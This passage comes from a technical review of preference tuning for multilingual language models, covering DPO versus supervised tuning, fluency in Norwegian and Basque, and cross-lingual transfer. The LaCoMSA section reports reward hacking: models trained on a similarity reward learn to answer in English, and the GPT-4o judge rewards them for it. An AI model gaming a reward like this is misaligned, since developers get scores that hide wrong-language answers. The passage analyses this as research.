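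One reason may be the quality of the smaller model's answers. Of the four answers in Zhang's talk to a question about making a video go viral on Facebook, the worst scores −12.7 and barely makes sense. The best scores 13.0 and gives structured advice, but it opens with "Creating Creating a viral video". Supervised tuning would teach the model to reproduce the doubled word along with the advice. In DPO, a fault that appears in both the preferred and rejected answers largely cancels out, because training depends on the difference between them.

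Supervised tuning used a learning rate of 0.0002, 40 times the rate for DPO. Zhang and colleagues chose both rates after a search, but a higher rate moves the weights further and makes forgetting more likely. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of DPO's advantage comes from comparing answers and how much from taking smaller steps. Testing supervised tuning at several lower rates would help separate the two effects.

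### Whose answers the model learns from

Zhang and colleagues next trained EuroLLM on answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The changes are again averages over seven languages.

| Training of the 9B model | Its own answers, one language | Its own answers, all languages | The 3B model's answers, one language | The 3B model's answers, all languages |
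|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best answer | −0.8 | 0.0 | −4.7 | −6.8 |
| DPO on pairs | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

In supervised tuning, changing which model wrote the answers changed the results by about four to seven points at the same learning rate. Some of this difference must be due to quality, since the smaller model writes worse answers. A fairer test would use answers from another model as good as EuroLLM.

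The source of the answers mattered much less in DPO. Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support the sharp contrast they describe between the two sources. EuroLLM improved in 8 of 14 combinations with the smaller model's answers and in 10 of 14 with its own. Excluding Italian, which had one unusual test, single-language DPO gained 0.2 points with either source. The model's own answers still had a small advantage when training covered all the languages.

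Their finding that offline DPO beat online DPO is also limited. They tested it only in Danish and call it suggestive.

Translating the prompts brought no clear benefit either. DPO on answers to translated prompts beat DPO on English prompts and answers in four of six languages (German, French, Italian and Dutch). Across the five languages other than Italian, though, the English data gave a slightly larger average gain, 0.6 points compared with 0.3. A developer could therefore try English pairs first and skip translation, at least for languages the model already handles well.

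The language of the prompt did matter when the training data mixed languages. In the pooled dataset, the chosen answer to a prompt could be in French and the rejected one in Danish. EuroLLM gained 0.4 points on average when the prompt was in the language of the chosen answer. It lost 0.6 points when the prompt was in a random language and 0.9 when it was in the language of the rejected answer. In that last case, training rewards the model for answering a Danish question in French. Italian was again an exception, and without it the loss would be 2.2 points.

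Another drawback of pooling is that scores can favour one language. In the version of the dataset that Zhang presented, English supplied 7,284 of about 20,000 chosen answers, though it was only one of seven languages.

Forgetting also affected languages outside the training data. After supervised tuning on all seven languages, EuroLLM lost 5.7 points in Norwegian, 8.2 in Portuguese and 5.2 in Swedish. After DPO, it gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points in each.

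### Chat quality under two judges

Fixed benchmarks measure chat quality poorly, so Zhang and colleagues also compared answers to 498 open-ended prompts per language. The table shows the DPO models' length-controlled win rates against the original models. The judges were Qwen3.6 35B and Magistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral.

| Language | 9B, Qwen judge | 9B, Magistral judge | 3B, Qwen judge | 3B, Magistral judge |
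|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8% | 51.1% | 61.0% | 49.3% |
| Dutch | 58.4% | 55.2% | 66.3% | 53.7% |
| English | 54.9% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 47.4% |
| French | 58.3% | 54.4% | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| German | 56.8% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Italian | 54.5% | 53.9% | 60.7% | 50.4% |
| Spanish | 57.0% | 53.0% | 61.3% | 54.9% |

The 9-billion-parameter model improved under both judges, averaging 56.2% and 54.2%. The smaller model led the original by 5.5 to 16.3 points under the Qwen judge, but by at most 4.9 points under Magistral, with no lead in Danish or English.

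The reward model that labelled the training pairs was also built on a Qwen model, so part of the gain may reflect preferences it shares with the Qwen judge.

Magistral is also the less accurate judge, which pulls its results towards 50%. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and its errors are random, a true win rate of $p$ appears as

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p).$$

On the translated comparisons of M-RewardBench, the Qwen judge was right 90.8% of the time and Magistral 78.9%. If those rates applied here, the 9-billion-parameter model's 56.2% under Qwen would fall to 54.4% under Magistral, which is almost exactly the observed figure. The smaller model's 61.0% would fall to 57.8%, but the observed average was 51.8%. Random errors could explain all of the difference between the judges for the larger model, but only about a third of it for the smaller one. Most of the smaller model's apparent gain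 may come from preferences that the Qwen judge shares with the reward model.

These win rates compare each model only with its own earlier version. Before DPO, EuroLLM won 10% to 17% of comparisons with Gemma 3 12B, and DPO raised this by at most 4.9 percentage points. In separate runs for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, EuroLLM trained with DPO also beat the original EuroLLM. No human raters checked these results, and a judge's verdicts on Maltese are hard to trust without human checks. The study did not measure fluency separately.

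### Fluency in Norwegian

Samuel and colleagues did measure fluency in their Norwegian study, published in December 2025. They started with NorMistral 11B, which had received extensive further pretraining on Norwegian text. After a short round of supervised tuning on 1,000 English examples, they continued training the model in two different ways.

The first model learned from its own answers through reinforcement learning. At each step it wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts translated into Norwegian. Mistral Nemo 12B graded the answers for correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, using a human-written English answer as a reference. The grading instructions didn't target fluency, but they capped the score at two out of ten if the model answered a Norwegian question in English. The update resembled GRPO, with a light KL penalty, and changed all the model's weights.

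Samuel and colleagues trained the second model with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, using reference answers translated into Norwegian. Tower-Plus, a 72-billion-parameter model, did the translation and was the best open translation model they could find.

Five native speakers then compared the fluency of the models' answers to 100 prompts. They also rated Mistral Nemo, the judge used in the first model's training.

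| Comparison | Win rate of the first-named model |
|---|---|
| Own answers against translated SFT | 67.5% |
| Own answers against Mistral Nemo | 91.8% |
| Translated SFT against Mistral Nemo | 87.5% |

About a third of the comparisons between the two Norwegian models were ties, so 67.5% corresponds to roughly 51 wins, 33 ties and 16 losses per 100 comparisons. The margin of error is about seven points. Training the model on its own answers clearly made it more fluent than training it on translated answers did, but the model trained on translations still produced good Norwegian most of the time.

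The translated model's faults were occasional phrases with English structure. Asked to describe the Eurovision Song Contest, one version of the model began "Først arrangert i 1956, er Eurovision Song Contest …", which follows the English "First held in 1956, the Eurovision Song Contest is …". Samuel and colleagues call this almost ungrammatical in Norwegian. Another version wrote "på en natt i mai" for "on one night in May", where Norwegian needs no preposition.

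The study shows that reinforcement learning can protect fluency. It didn't test DPO or supervised tuning on the model's own answers, so a simpler method might protect fluency equally well.

### Eight judges and a little translated text

Samuel and colleagues also trained a scorer to rate Norwegian fluency, using corrected essays by language learners and native sentences paired with versions translated into English and back. Where the human raters had a clear preference, the scorer matched it 85.5% of the time. It gave 92.2 out of 100 to the model trained on its own answers, 85.7 to the model trained on translated answers and 65.3 to Mistral Nemo. The scorer was built on NorMistral, so it might be biased towards NorMistral's style, but it ranked the models in the same order as the human raters did.

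A judge has to understand Norwegian to grade it, but it doesn't have to write it well. When the reinforcement learning was repeated with eight different judges, whose fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, the resulting policies all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between judge and policy fluency was 0.067, or practically zero. The policy trained with the least fluent judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 93.1.

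The short supervised stage before reinforcement learning affected the policy's fluency more than the judge's fluency did. The table shows the policy's fluency after reinforcement learning for each way of using the 1,000 examples in the supervised stage.

| First stage | Final fluency |
|---|---|
| English examples, one pass | 94.2 |
| English examples, two passes | 93.2 |
| English examples, four passes | 92.8 |
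| Translated examples, one pass | 91.0 |

A single pass over the translated examples took only about 31 training steps, but its effect persisted after reinforcement learning. The difference of 3.2 points is larger than the range among the eight judges. It is still small, and repeated runs would show how reliable it is.

Better translation reduces the problem. After supervised tuning on the full translated dataset, fluency was 68.2 with a small traditional translation system, 82.4 with the 10.7-billion-parameter MADLAD-400, and 85.7 with Tower-Plus. All these translators date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer one might narrow the remaining gap.

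### Why a model's own answers protect its fluency

The two methods push on unusual wording very differently. Before a model picks the next token, it gives every possible token a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose a token has probability $p$. Supervised tuning on an example that contains this token raises its raw score in proportion to

$$1-p.$$

Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers changes each token's raw score, on average, in proportion to the token's probability times its advantage. This resembles the rule given earlier for whole answers.

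Suppose a fluent model would begin a literally translated phrase only 1% of the time. If the phrase appears in a training example, supervised tuning pushes the model towards it with a strength of 0.99. In reinforcement learning, the push would be 0.01, even if answers with the phrase earned one point more than average. Supervised tuning therefore pushes hardest towards the wording the model is least likely to produce, while reinforcement learning mostly adjusts wording it already uses.

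This rule may also explain why the judges' own fluency mattered so little. If a judge gives an idiomatic phrase and a clumsy one the same score, training more strongly reinforces the phrase the model already uses more often, so a fluent model stays fluent. A judge that strongly prefers translationese could still do harm over a long training run by repeatedly rewarding the model's occasional clumsy phrases.

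DPO on the model's own answers offers similar protection, because the model generates both the chosen and rejected answers and so never has to imitate a translator's writing.

### When the base model doesn't write well

Training a model on its own answers can preserve good Norwegian, but it can't supply Norwegian the model never learned, and it can reinforce clumsy phrasing the model already favors. The hypothetical policy from the earlier examples gives "jeg vil se deg neste gang" a probability of 30% and "sees neste gang" only 10%. If a judge gave both the same above-average reward, reinforcement learning would at first push the clumsy first phrase three times as hard.

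Samuel and colleagues saw the fluency score rise from 87.5 to about 93 within the first 50 training steps, mostly because the model stopped answering some Norwegian questions in English. The scorer had counted those answers as poor Norwegian. Once the model answered consistently in Norwegian, its fluency score stopped rising, although the quality of its answers continued to improve.

Idiomatic language therefore has to come from pretraining, and models learn it slowly. Kunz followed the 8-billion-parameter Swedish model through 18,833 steps of further pretraining. On tests of word order and missing words, the model had reached 95% of its final accuracy before this training began. It needed 5,325 steps to reach that level on choosing idiomatic wording over translationese, longer than for any other skill tested. The 135-million-parameter models never passed 70% accuracy on that test, even after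 25 billion tokens of Swedish, so a very small model may have little idiomatic preference to protect.

Results from Basque help show when translated examples do harm. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) tuned 17 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Basque text, English examples and the same examples translated into Basque. About 1,680 Basque speakers compared the answers, judging language quality separately from content. The table gives the ratings for language quality (higher is better).

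| Starting model | English examples | Translated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with Basque text in the mixture | 1027 | 1002 |
| Base model already pretrained on Basque | 1014 | 991 |
| The same, with more Basque text in the mixture | 1026 | 994 |
| Chat model, with Basque text in the mixture | 1036 | 1034 |

All three versions that started from a base model wrote better Basque after English examples than after translated ones. The differences are small, since 32 points on the usual Elo scale would mean winning about 55% of comparisons. Kunz suggests that mixing native text into training might preserve idiom, but in Basque this didn't eliminate the difference for the base models. Translated examples did not measurably harm the version that started from a chat model, perhaps because it could already answer and had less to learn from them.

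Translated examples helped a great deal when the model initially wrote poor Basque. The original Llama chat model had a language rating of 783. Training it on translated examples alone raised the rating to 943, while training on plain Basque text alone raised it to 974. Basque text combined with English examples raised it to 1036. The best of these methods used no translated answers, which agrees with the Norwegian results.

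A developer should have native speakers read some of the starting model's output before choosing a method. If the model already writes naturally, the safest way to preserve this is to fine-tune it briefly on English examples and then preference-tune it on its own answers. If it doesn't, more pretraining on native text should come first, with translated examples as a fallback for languages with too little native text.

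## Whether preference tuning in one language improves others

Training a model on its own Norwegian answers still requires Norwegian prompts and a scorer that works in Norwegian. Both could be unnecessary if tuning on English preference pairs also improves the model's Norwegian answers, an effect called policy transfer.

The simplest experiments tune a model on English preference data and test it in other languages. Others tune on several languages and test in the same ones, to see whether preference pairs in one language help the rest. A few also test in languages absent from the preference data, though those languages were normally in the model's pretraining data and sometimes in its supervised tuning data.

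### How a training step in one language affects another

Suppose a developer takes one small DPO step on an English pair whose margin is $m_{\text{en}}$. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and plain gradient descent, the margin of a Norwegian pair changes by about

$$\Delta m_{\text{no}} \approx \eta\,\sigma(-m_{\text{en}})\;\nabla_\theta m_{\text{en}}\cdot\nabla_\theta m_{\text{no}}.$$

The outcome depends on the product of the two gradients, which is positive if the same weight changes help both pairs, close to zero if the pairs depend on different weights, and negative if helping one pair hurts the other.

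An English preference pair that favors a clear explanation over a muddled one may well improve the model's Norwegian too. English pairs seem less likely to teach the model to prefer "sees neste gang" to "jeg vil se deg neste gang", because English speakers never face that choice.

### English alone or several languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) ran the first large experiment, described in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They started with Cohere's Aya 23 8B, a model that had received supervised tuning in 23 languages but no preference tuning. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two answers to each. One Cohere model answered directly in the target language. Another answered in English, and its answer was machine-translated. A reward model ranked the two answers, and the translated one lost 91% of the time, so training on these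 pairs also taught Aya to avoid translated wording.

The table gives win rates against the original Aya, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dang and colleagues list ties separately, so these and the later win rates from their study count each tie as half a win. RLOO used the same prompts and reward model as DPO, but it scored answers that Aya generated during training.

| Languages in the preference data | Prompts | DPO, all 23 languages | DPO, untrained languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | RLOO, untrained languages |
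|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,000 | 51% | 51% | 54% | 54% |
| English, German, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese | 50,000 | 52% | 52% | 59% | 60% |
| All 23 | 50,000 | 55% | – | 58% | – |
| All 23 | 230,000 | 56% | – | 58% | – |

English-only DPO reached 59% in English, but hardly any of that gain carried over to other languages. English-only RLOO reached only about 55% in English, but gained nearly as much in other languages as it did in English. Dang and colleagues conclude that learning from answers the model generates during training generalises better. The DPO pairs also came from other models, so Aya may have learned features of their English wording that have no counterpart in Turkish or Hindi.

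RLOO improved most when four more languages were added. Judging from the averages, its win rate was about 58% in the five training languages and 60% in the 18 others, so having its own training data gave a language no extra benefit. DPO improved steadily as more languages were added. None of these win rates is adjusted for answer length. The longest RLOO run got worse after half a pass over the data, and Dang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation.

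English-only DPO transferred much better in a Llama 3 8B model that had been tuned only on English data. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* that after DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.0% to 17.2% in English, and from 4.7% to 11.0% on average in French, German, Russian and Spanish. Llama may have improved more than Aya because it had more room for easy improvement, whereas Aya had already learned to answer in all its languages.

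In *CONGRAD*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared training on 1,000 prompts in a single language with joint training on 100 prompts in each of ten languages. The models wrote four answers to each prompt, graded them, and were trained with DPO on the best and worst, for five rounds. Joint training took Llama 3 8B to a win rate of 66.5% against the original model, compared with 66.1% for single-language training, which used ten times as many prompts in the language tested. For Gemma 2 2B, joint training peaked at 59.5%, while single-language training never rose above 50%.

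Llama also averaged 66.8% in Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, which were not in the training data. So general chat quality can transfer almost completely between languages the model already handles, at least as judged by GPT-4o. Scores on fixed benchmarks change much less. The same joint training raised Llama's average on a multilingual knowledge test only from 48.7% to 49.5%.

### English training against toxicity in 17 languages

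English-only training has its largest effect on toxic text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each containing a harmless and a toxic continuation of the same text. They gave the models about 1,000 provocative prompts in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations per prompt. They counted a prompt as a failure if an automatic classifier labeled at least one of its 25 continuations toxic.

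For the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT, the average share of such prompts across the languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters started between 49% and 64% and ended between 14% and 23%. The researchers think the larger models improved less because they were trained with adapters, which changed under 2% of the weights, while the smaller models were fully fine-tuned.

mGPT's continuations became somewhat less fluent after training. They were less predictable, with perplexity, measured using a separate language model, rising from 18.7 to 23.7. Higher learning rates reduced toxicity further but also reduced fluency more.

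To explain the transfer, Li, Yong and Bach looked inside mGPT's feed-forward layers. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons,

$$\sum_j a_j(x)\,v_j,$$

where the activation $a_j$ depends on the text so far, and the fixed vector $v_j$ makes certain tokens more likely. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxic English text from the model's internal vectors, then picked the 100 neurons whose $v_j$ pointed most nearly in the toxic direction. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic prompts. Several of them promoted related words in many languages at once, such as sexual terms in English, Russian and Spanish.

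Lowering the activations of those 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 without any training. After English DPO, the same neurons were less active in every language. English pairs and Hindi pairs therefore depend partly on the same weights, which is the condition for transfer in the formula above. However, DPO may also reduce toxicity in other ways, and the researchers examined the neurons of only one model.

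They also found a way to predict transfer. Using 200 translated prompts, they measured how often mGPT's internal vector for a sentence could be used to identify its English counterpart. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity. Romance and Germanic languages did best on both measures. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions, and mGPT was trained on relatively little text in them.

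A developer can run this retrieval test before collecting any preference data. Norwegian, a Germanic language, would probably do well in a model trained on enough Norwegian text. With only 17 languages, however, the correlation may partly reflect how closely each language is related to English.

### Pairing rules that strengthen transfer

Several methods try to carry English preferences into another language deliberately. They differ mainly in how they choose the better answer.

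| Method | Answers compared | Which answer the method prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit cross-lingual rewards | The model's own answers in the target language | The one whose probability English DPO raised most, with a penalty for length |
| LaCoMSA | The model's own answers in the target language | The one closest in meaning to the model's English answers, if it is in the right language |
| CLO | The same answer in English and in translation | The one in the language of the prompt |
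| CRPO | A good and a bad answer, each in both languages | Good target-language answer, then good English, bad target-language and bad English |
| MPO | Safe and unsafe answers in several languages | The safe one, with similar strength in every language |

Implicit cross-lingual rewards rely on the result from the derivation of DPO that a tuned model contains a reward model. If $\pi_\theta$ is the English DPO model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before DPO, the score of a Spanish answer $y$ is

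$$R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English version of the prompt, with an instruction to answer in Spanish. The English prompt keeps the scorer close to the data it learned from. Yang and colleagues compared the resulting labels with GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language. Agreement averaged 65% in the four languages other than English. It was 56% when the scorer read the prompt in the target language, and 47% when it read an English translation of the answer.

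The model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts per language and was then trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. After two rounds, the average length-controlled win rate over five languages had risen from 12.3% to 18.2%. Gains varied more in smaller languages, where the win rate without length control rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. Answers in the main experiment also became a third longer on average, so win rates without length control probably overstate the improvement.

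Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, start from evidence that a model represents meaning similarly across languages in its middle layers. They reward a target-language answer $y$ by its average similarity to the $N$ answers that the model gives to the same question in English:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(h(y),\,h(y_i^{\text{en}})\big),$$

where $h$ is an answer's vector in the middle layer. This requires no reward model or translated answers. But it assumes that the English answer is the right one, so it can't teach the model that Norwegians do something differently.

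### Answers in the wrong language

The reward $r$ also has an obvious loophole. The easiest way to match an English answer is to write in English. Tran and colleagues therefore compute a language score $\phi$ from the last layer, which is positive when the answer is closer to typical target-language text than to English. The full reward is

$$r\,\sigma\big(0.5\,[\phi - r]\big).$$

Suppose a model answers a Norwegian question once in English, with $r = 0.9$ and $\phi = -0.3$, and once in Norwegian, with $r = 0.8$ and $\phi = 0.3$. The English answer has the higher first reward, but the Norwegian answer has the higher full reward, 0.35 compared with 0.32.

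Tran and colleagues trained the same Llama model that Yang and colleagues used, both with and without the language score. The table shows the length-controlled win rate averaged over five languages, and how often the model answered in the right language for the four non-English ones.

| Training | Win rate | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| English DPO only | 12.3% | 75.8% |
| Two rounds without the language score | 6.4% | 0.6% |
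| Two rounds with the language score | 19.1% | 88.6% |

Without the language score, the model almost entirely stopped using the other languages. With the score, its win rate was slightly higher than the 18.2% from implicit cross-lingual rewards, but it still answered in the wrong language about one time in nine.

A second chat test did not reveal this failure. After one round without the language score, the model's marks from GPT-4o on the Russian test rose from 6.0 to 8.2 out of ten, although only 30% of its answers were in Russian. GPT-4o evidently gave high marks to good English answers. Anyone reporting a transfer result should therefore use a language detector and give the share of answers in the right language alongside the win rate.

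Cross-lingual optimisation (CLO) targets this problem. For a Norwegian prompt, for example, the chosen answer would be "sees neste gang" and the rejected one "see you next time". For an English prompt, the roles would be reversed. Because both answers mean the same thing, the pair teaches the model which language to use, but not what makes an answer good. A supervised term on the target-language answers is meant to teach the rest.

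Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, applied cross-lingual optimization (CLO) to five base models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, using 6,400 English examples and their machine translations. Llama 3 8B tuned with CLO beat the same model tuned with supervised learning in 83.0% of comparisons in Swahili, 77.8% in Korean and 54.6% in German. In Swahili, CLO with 3,200 examples did better than supervised tuning with 6,400.

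The judge had instructions to consider whether the answer was in the right language, so part of the Swahili gain comes from the model no longer answering in English. Accuracy in Swahili reading comprehension barely changed, rising from 42.0% to 42.6%. On a knowledge test where the model had to write out its answer, the score rose from 27.6% to 33.4%.

CLO normally trains only the attention layers, which worked as well as full fine-tuning in Chinese and Korean. In Swahili, the attention-only version of Llama 2 7B won 30% of comparisons against the fully tuned one and lost 70%. This fits earlier evidence that restricted training falls short when a model still has much of the language to learn. The chosen answers came from a translation system with 1.2 billion parameters, and nobody measured their effect on fluency.

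### A retest, and losses in low-resource languages

CLO did much worse in a comparison by an overlapping team. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO) and compared it with CLO and with ordinary DPO on pairs in both languages. They sampled 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and translated them with a GPT-5 model.

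CRPO uses all four answers to a prompt: the good and the bad one, in the target language and in English. Its loss adds up every comparison in the ranking,

$$\sum_{i\ \text{above}\ j} w_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big), \qquad s_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

With equal weights and only two answers, this is the DPO loss. The weights $w_{ij}$ depend on how far apart two answers should be and where the model currently ranks them. A good English answer ranks above a bad target-language one, so the model can't do well just by answering in the right language. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B against its supervised version.

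| Language | DPO | CLO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2% | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| Indonesian | 59.2% | 52.4% | 68.0% |
| Korean | 65.0% | 53.9% | 68.5% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 35.7% | 53.9% |

CLO did worse than ordinary DPO in 12 of 15 cases across three models and five languages. Its win rate in Swahili was 83.0% in the original study and 43.8% in this later one. The reason for the drop is unclear because the training data, translator and judge all changed between the studies. But CLO's advantage evidently depends on the set-up.

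DPO and CLO both scored below 50% in Swahili and Bengali with all three models, which means preference tuning made the answers worse than supervised tuning alone. CRPO avoided this in three of the six cases. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to unstable training when a model barely knows the language. They used one learning rate for every language, and a lower one might have done less damage in the languages the models knew least.

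CRPO's results also depend on the ranking order and the loss. Ranking both Swahili answers above both English ones raised the win rate in Swahili from 61.9% to 67.4%, but lowered it by about two points in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. Models trained on the same kind of data with an older ranking loss won at most a quarter of comparisons against the supervised model. CRPO is promising for languages where ordinary DPO fails, but another team needs to test it.

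Transfer between languages is also limited in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that much of the improvement in one language carried over to others, and that English was often not the best source. Bengali training transferred best to Chinese in two Qwen3 models. But Swahili and Telugu gained less from other languages and more from their own data. Meta-learning from other languages' preferences may have the same limit, since it was tested only on Arabic and Romance languages.

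### Conflicts between languages

Joint training can also go wrong when languages pull the weights in different directions. ConGrad, the method that gives *CONGRAD* its name, looks for such conflicts in the gradients. It averages each language's gradients during one round of DPO. If the gradient $g$ for one language has a negative product with the gradient $G'$ for another, it removes the conflicting part:

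$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g\cdot G'}{\lVert G'\rVert^2}\,G'.$$

It sums the corrected gradients and, in the next round, keeps the half of the new pairs whose gradients best match that sum.

This raised Llama's final win rate from 66.5% to 72.6%, and Gemma's best result from 59.5% to 68.6%. Keeping a random half of the pairs instead gave Llama 66.3%, so the choice of pairs mattered. Llama's average in the three untrained languages again matched its average in the trained ones, at 72.6%.

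A much simpler filter did nearly as well. It kept the pairs with the largest difference between the model's own grades for the two answers, and reached 70.6% for Llama and 67.7% for Gemma. The two filters' selections overlapped only slightly more than two random selections would, so Li and colleagues suggest combining them. A small team could start with the simpler filter, which needs no gradients, and probably get most of the benefit.

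Losses in English are less consistent. When Dang and colleagues spread 50,000 prompts over 23 languages, DPO's win rate in English fell from 59% to 54%. They interpret the drop as interference between languages, but the amount of English training data had also fallen by more than 95%, and each win rate has a margin of error of about six points. With 10,000 prompts per language, the English win rate reached 63%.

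Lee and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B give conflicting evidence about whether CLO preserves English ability. On an English knowledge test, the model scored 50.7% after supervised tuning on English alone, 34.1% after supervised tuning on English and Korean together, and 51.0% after CLO. In English reading comprehension, however, the CLO version scored 58.8% and the supervised version 70.6%. A developer whose users also write in English should test both knowledge and reading comprehension.

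### Whether suppression transfers better than knowledge or style

The toxicity result suggests why preference tuning in English might change some behaviours in other languages but not others. Suppressing a behaviour only requires the model to do less of something it already does. If the same neurons produce the behaviour in every language, training on English pairs can reduce their activity in all languages. Teaching local knowledge, however, requires facts that English pairs don't contain, and teaching idiom requires choices that don't exist in English.

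Two studies suggest that local knowledge and style may transfer poorly between languages. In Guo and colleagues' tests of local culture, training on preference pairs translated from English produced only a sixth of the gain in Chinese that native pairs did. Whitehouse and colleagues' judge model, which had to rate fluency and local expressions, got worse after training on English data alone. Neither study cleanly tests whether preference tuning a model in one language improves its responses in another, since the first used translated pairs and the second trained a judge.

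Safety training is a counterexample. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests also suppresses a behaviour, but Li, Yong and Bach cite several earlier studies in which refusals transferred poorly to low-resource languages, and one in which they transferred poorly even to Chinese. A plausible reason is that the model must first understand that a request is harmful, which isn't necessary for continuing a text without insults.

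MPO (multilingual reward gap optimisation) addresses this weakness. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), it optimises the gap between the rewards for safe and unsafe answers across languages, without requiring separate preference pairs in each one. The review reports that MPO consistently beat RLHF and DPO on multilingual safety tests, even with noisy data. These results imply that safety training in English alone doesn't fully carry over to other languages.

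General chat quality is a counterexample of the opposite kind, because a model learns to give fuller and better-organised answers, yet this transferred almost completely to untrained languages in Dang and colleagues' RLOO runs and in *CONGRAD*. The distinction between suppressing and teaching a behaviour therefore doesn't predict transfer very well. A better predictor is whether the model already represents the relevant feature the same way in both languages, as it seems to do for insults and for clear structure. This would also explain why toxicity fell least in the languages that mGPT represented least like English.

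The existing studies can't settle the question because they used different models, languages and measures. A direct test would run English-only DPO on one model with three sets of preference pairs (toxicity, harmful requests and general helpfulness) and measure all three in the same languages. Native speakers could rate fluency before and after each run to show whether English training makes a phrase like "sees neste gang" rarer or has no effect on it.
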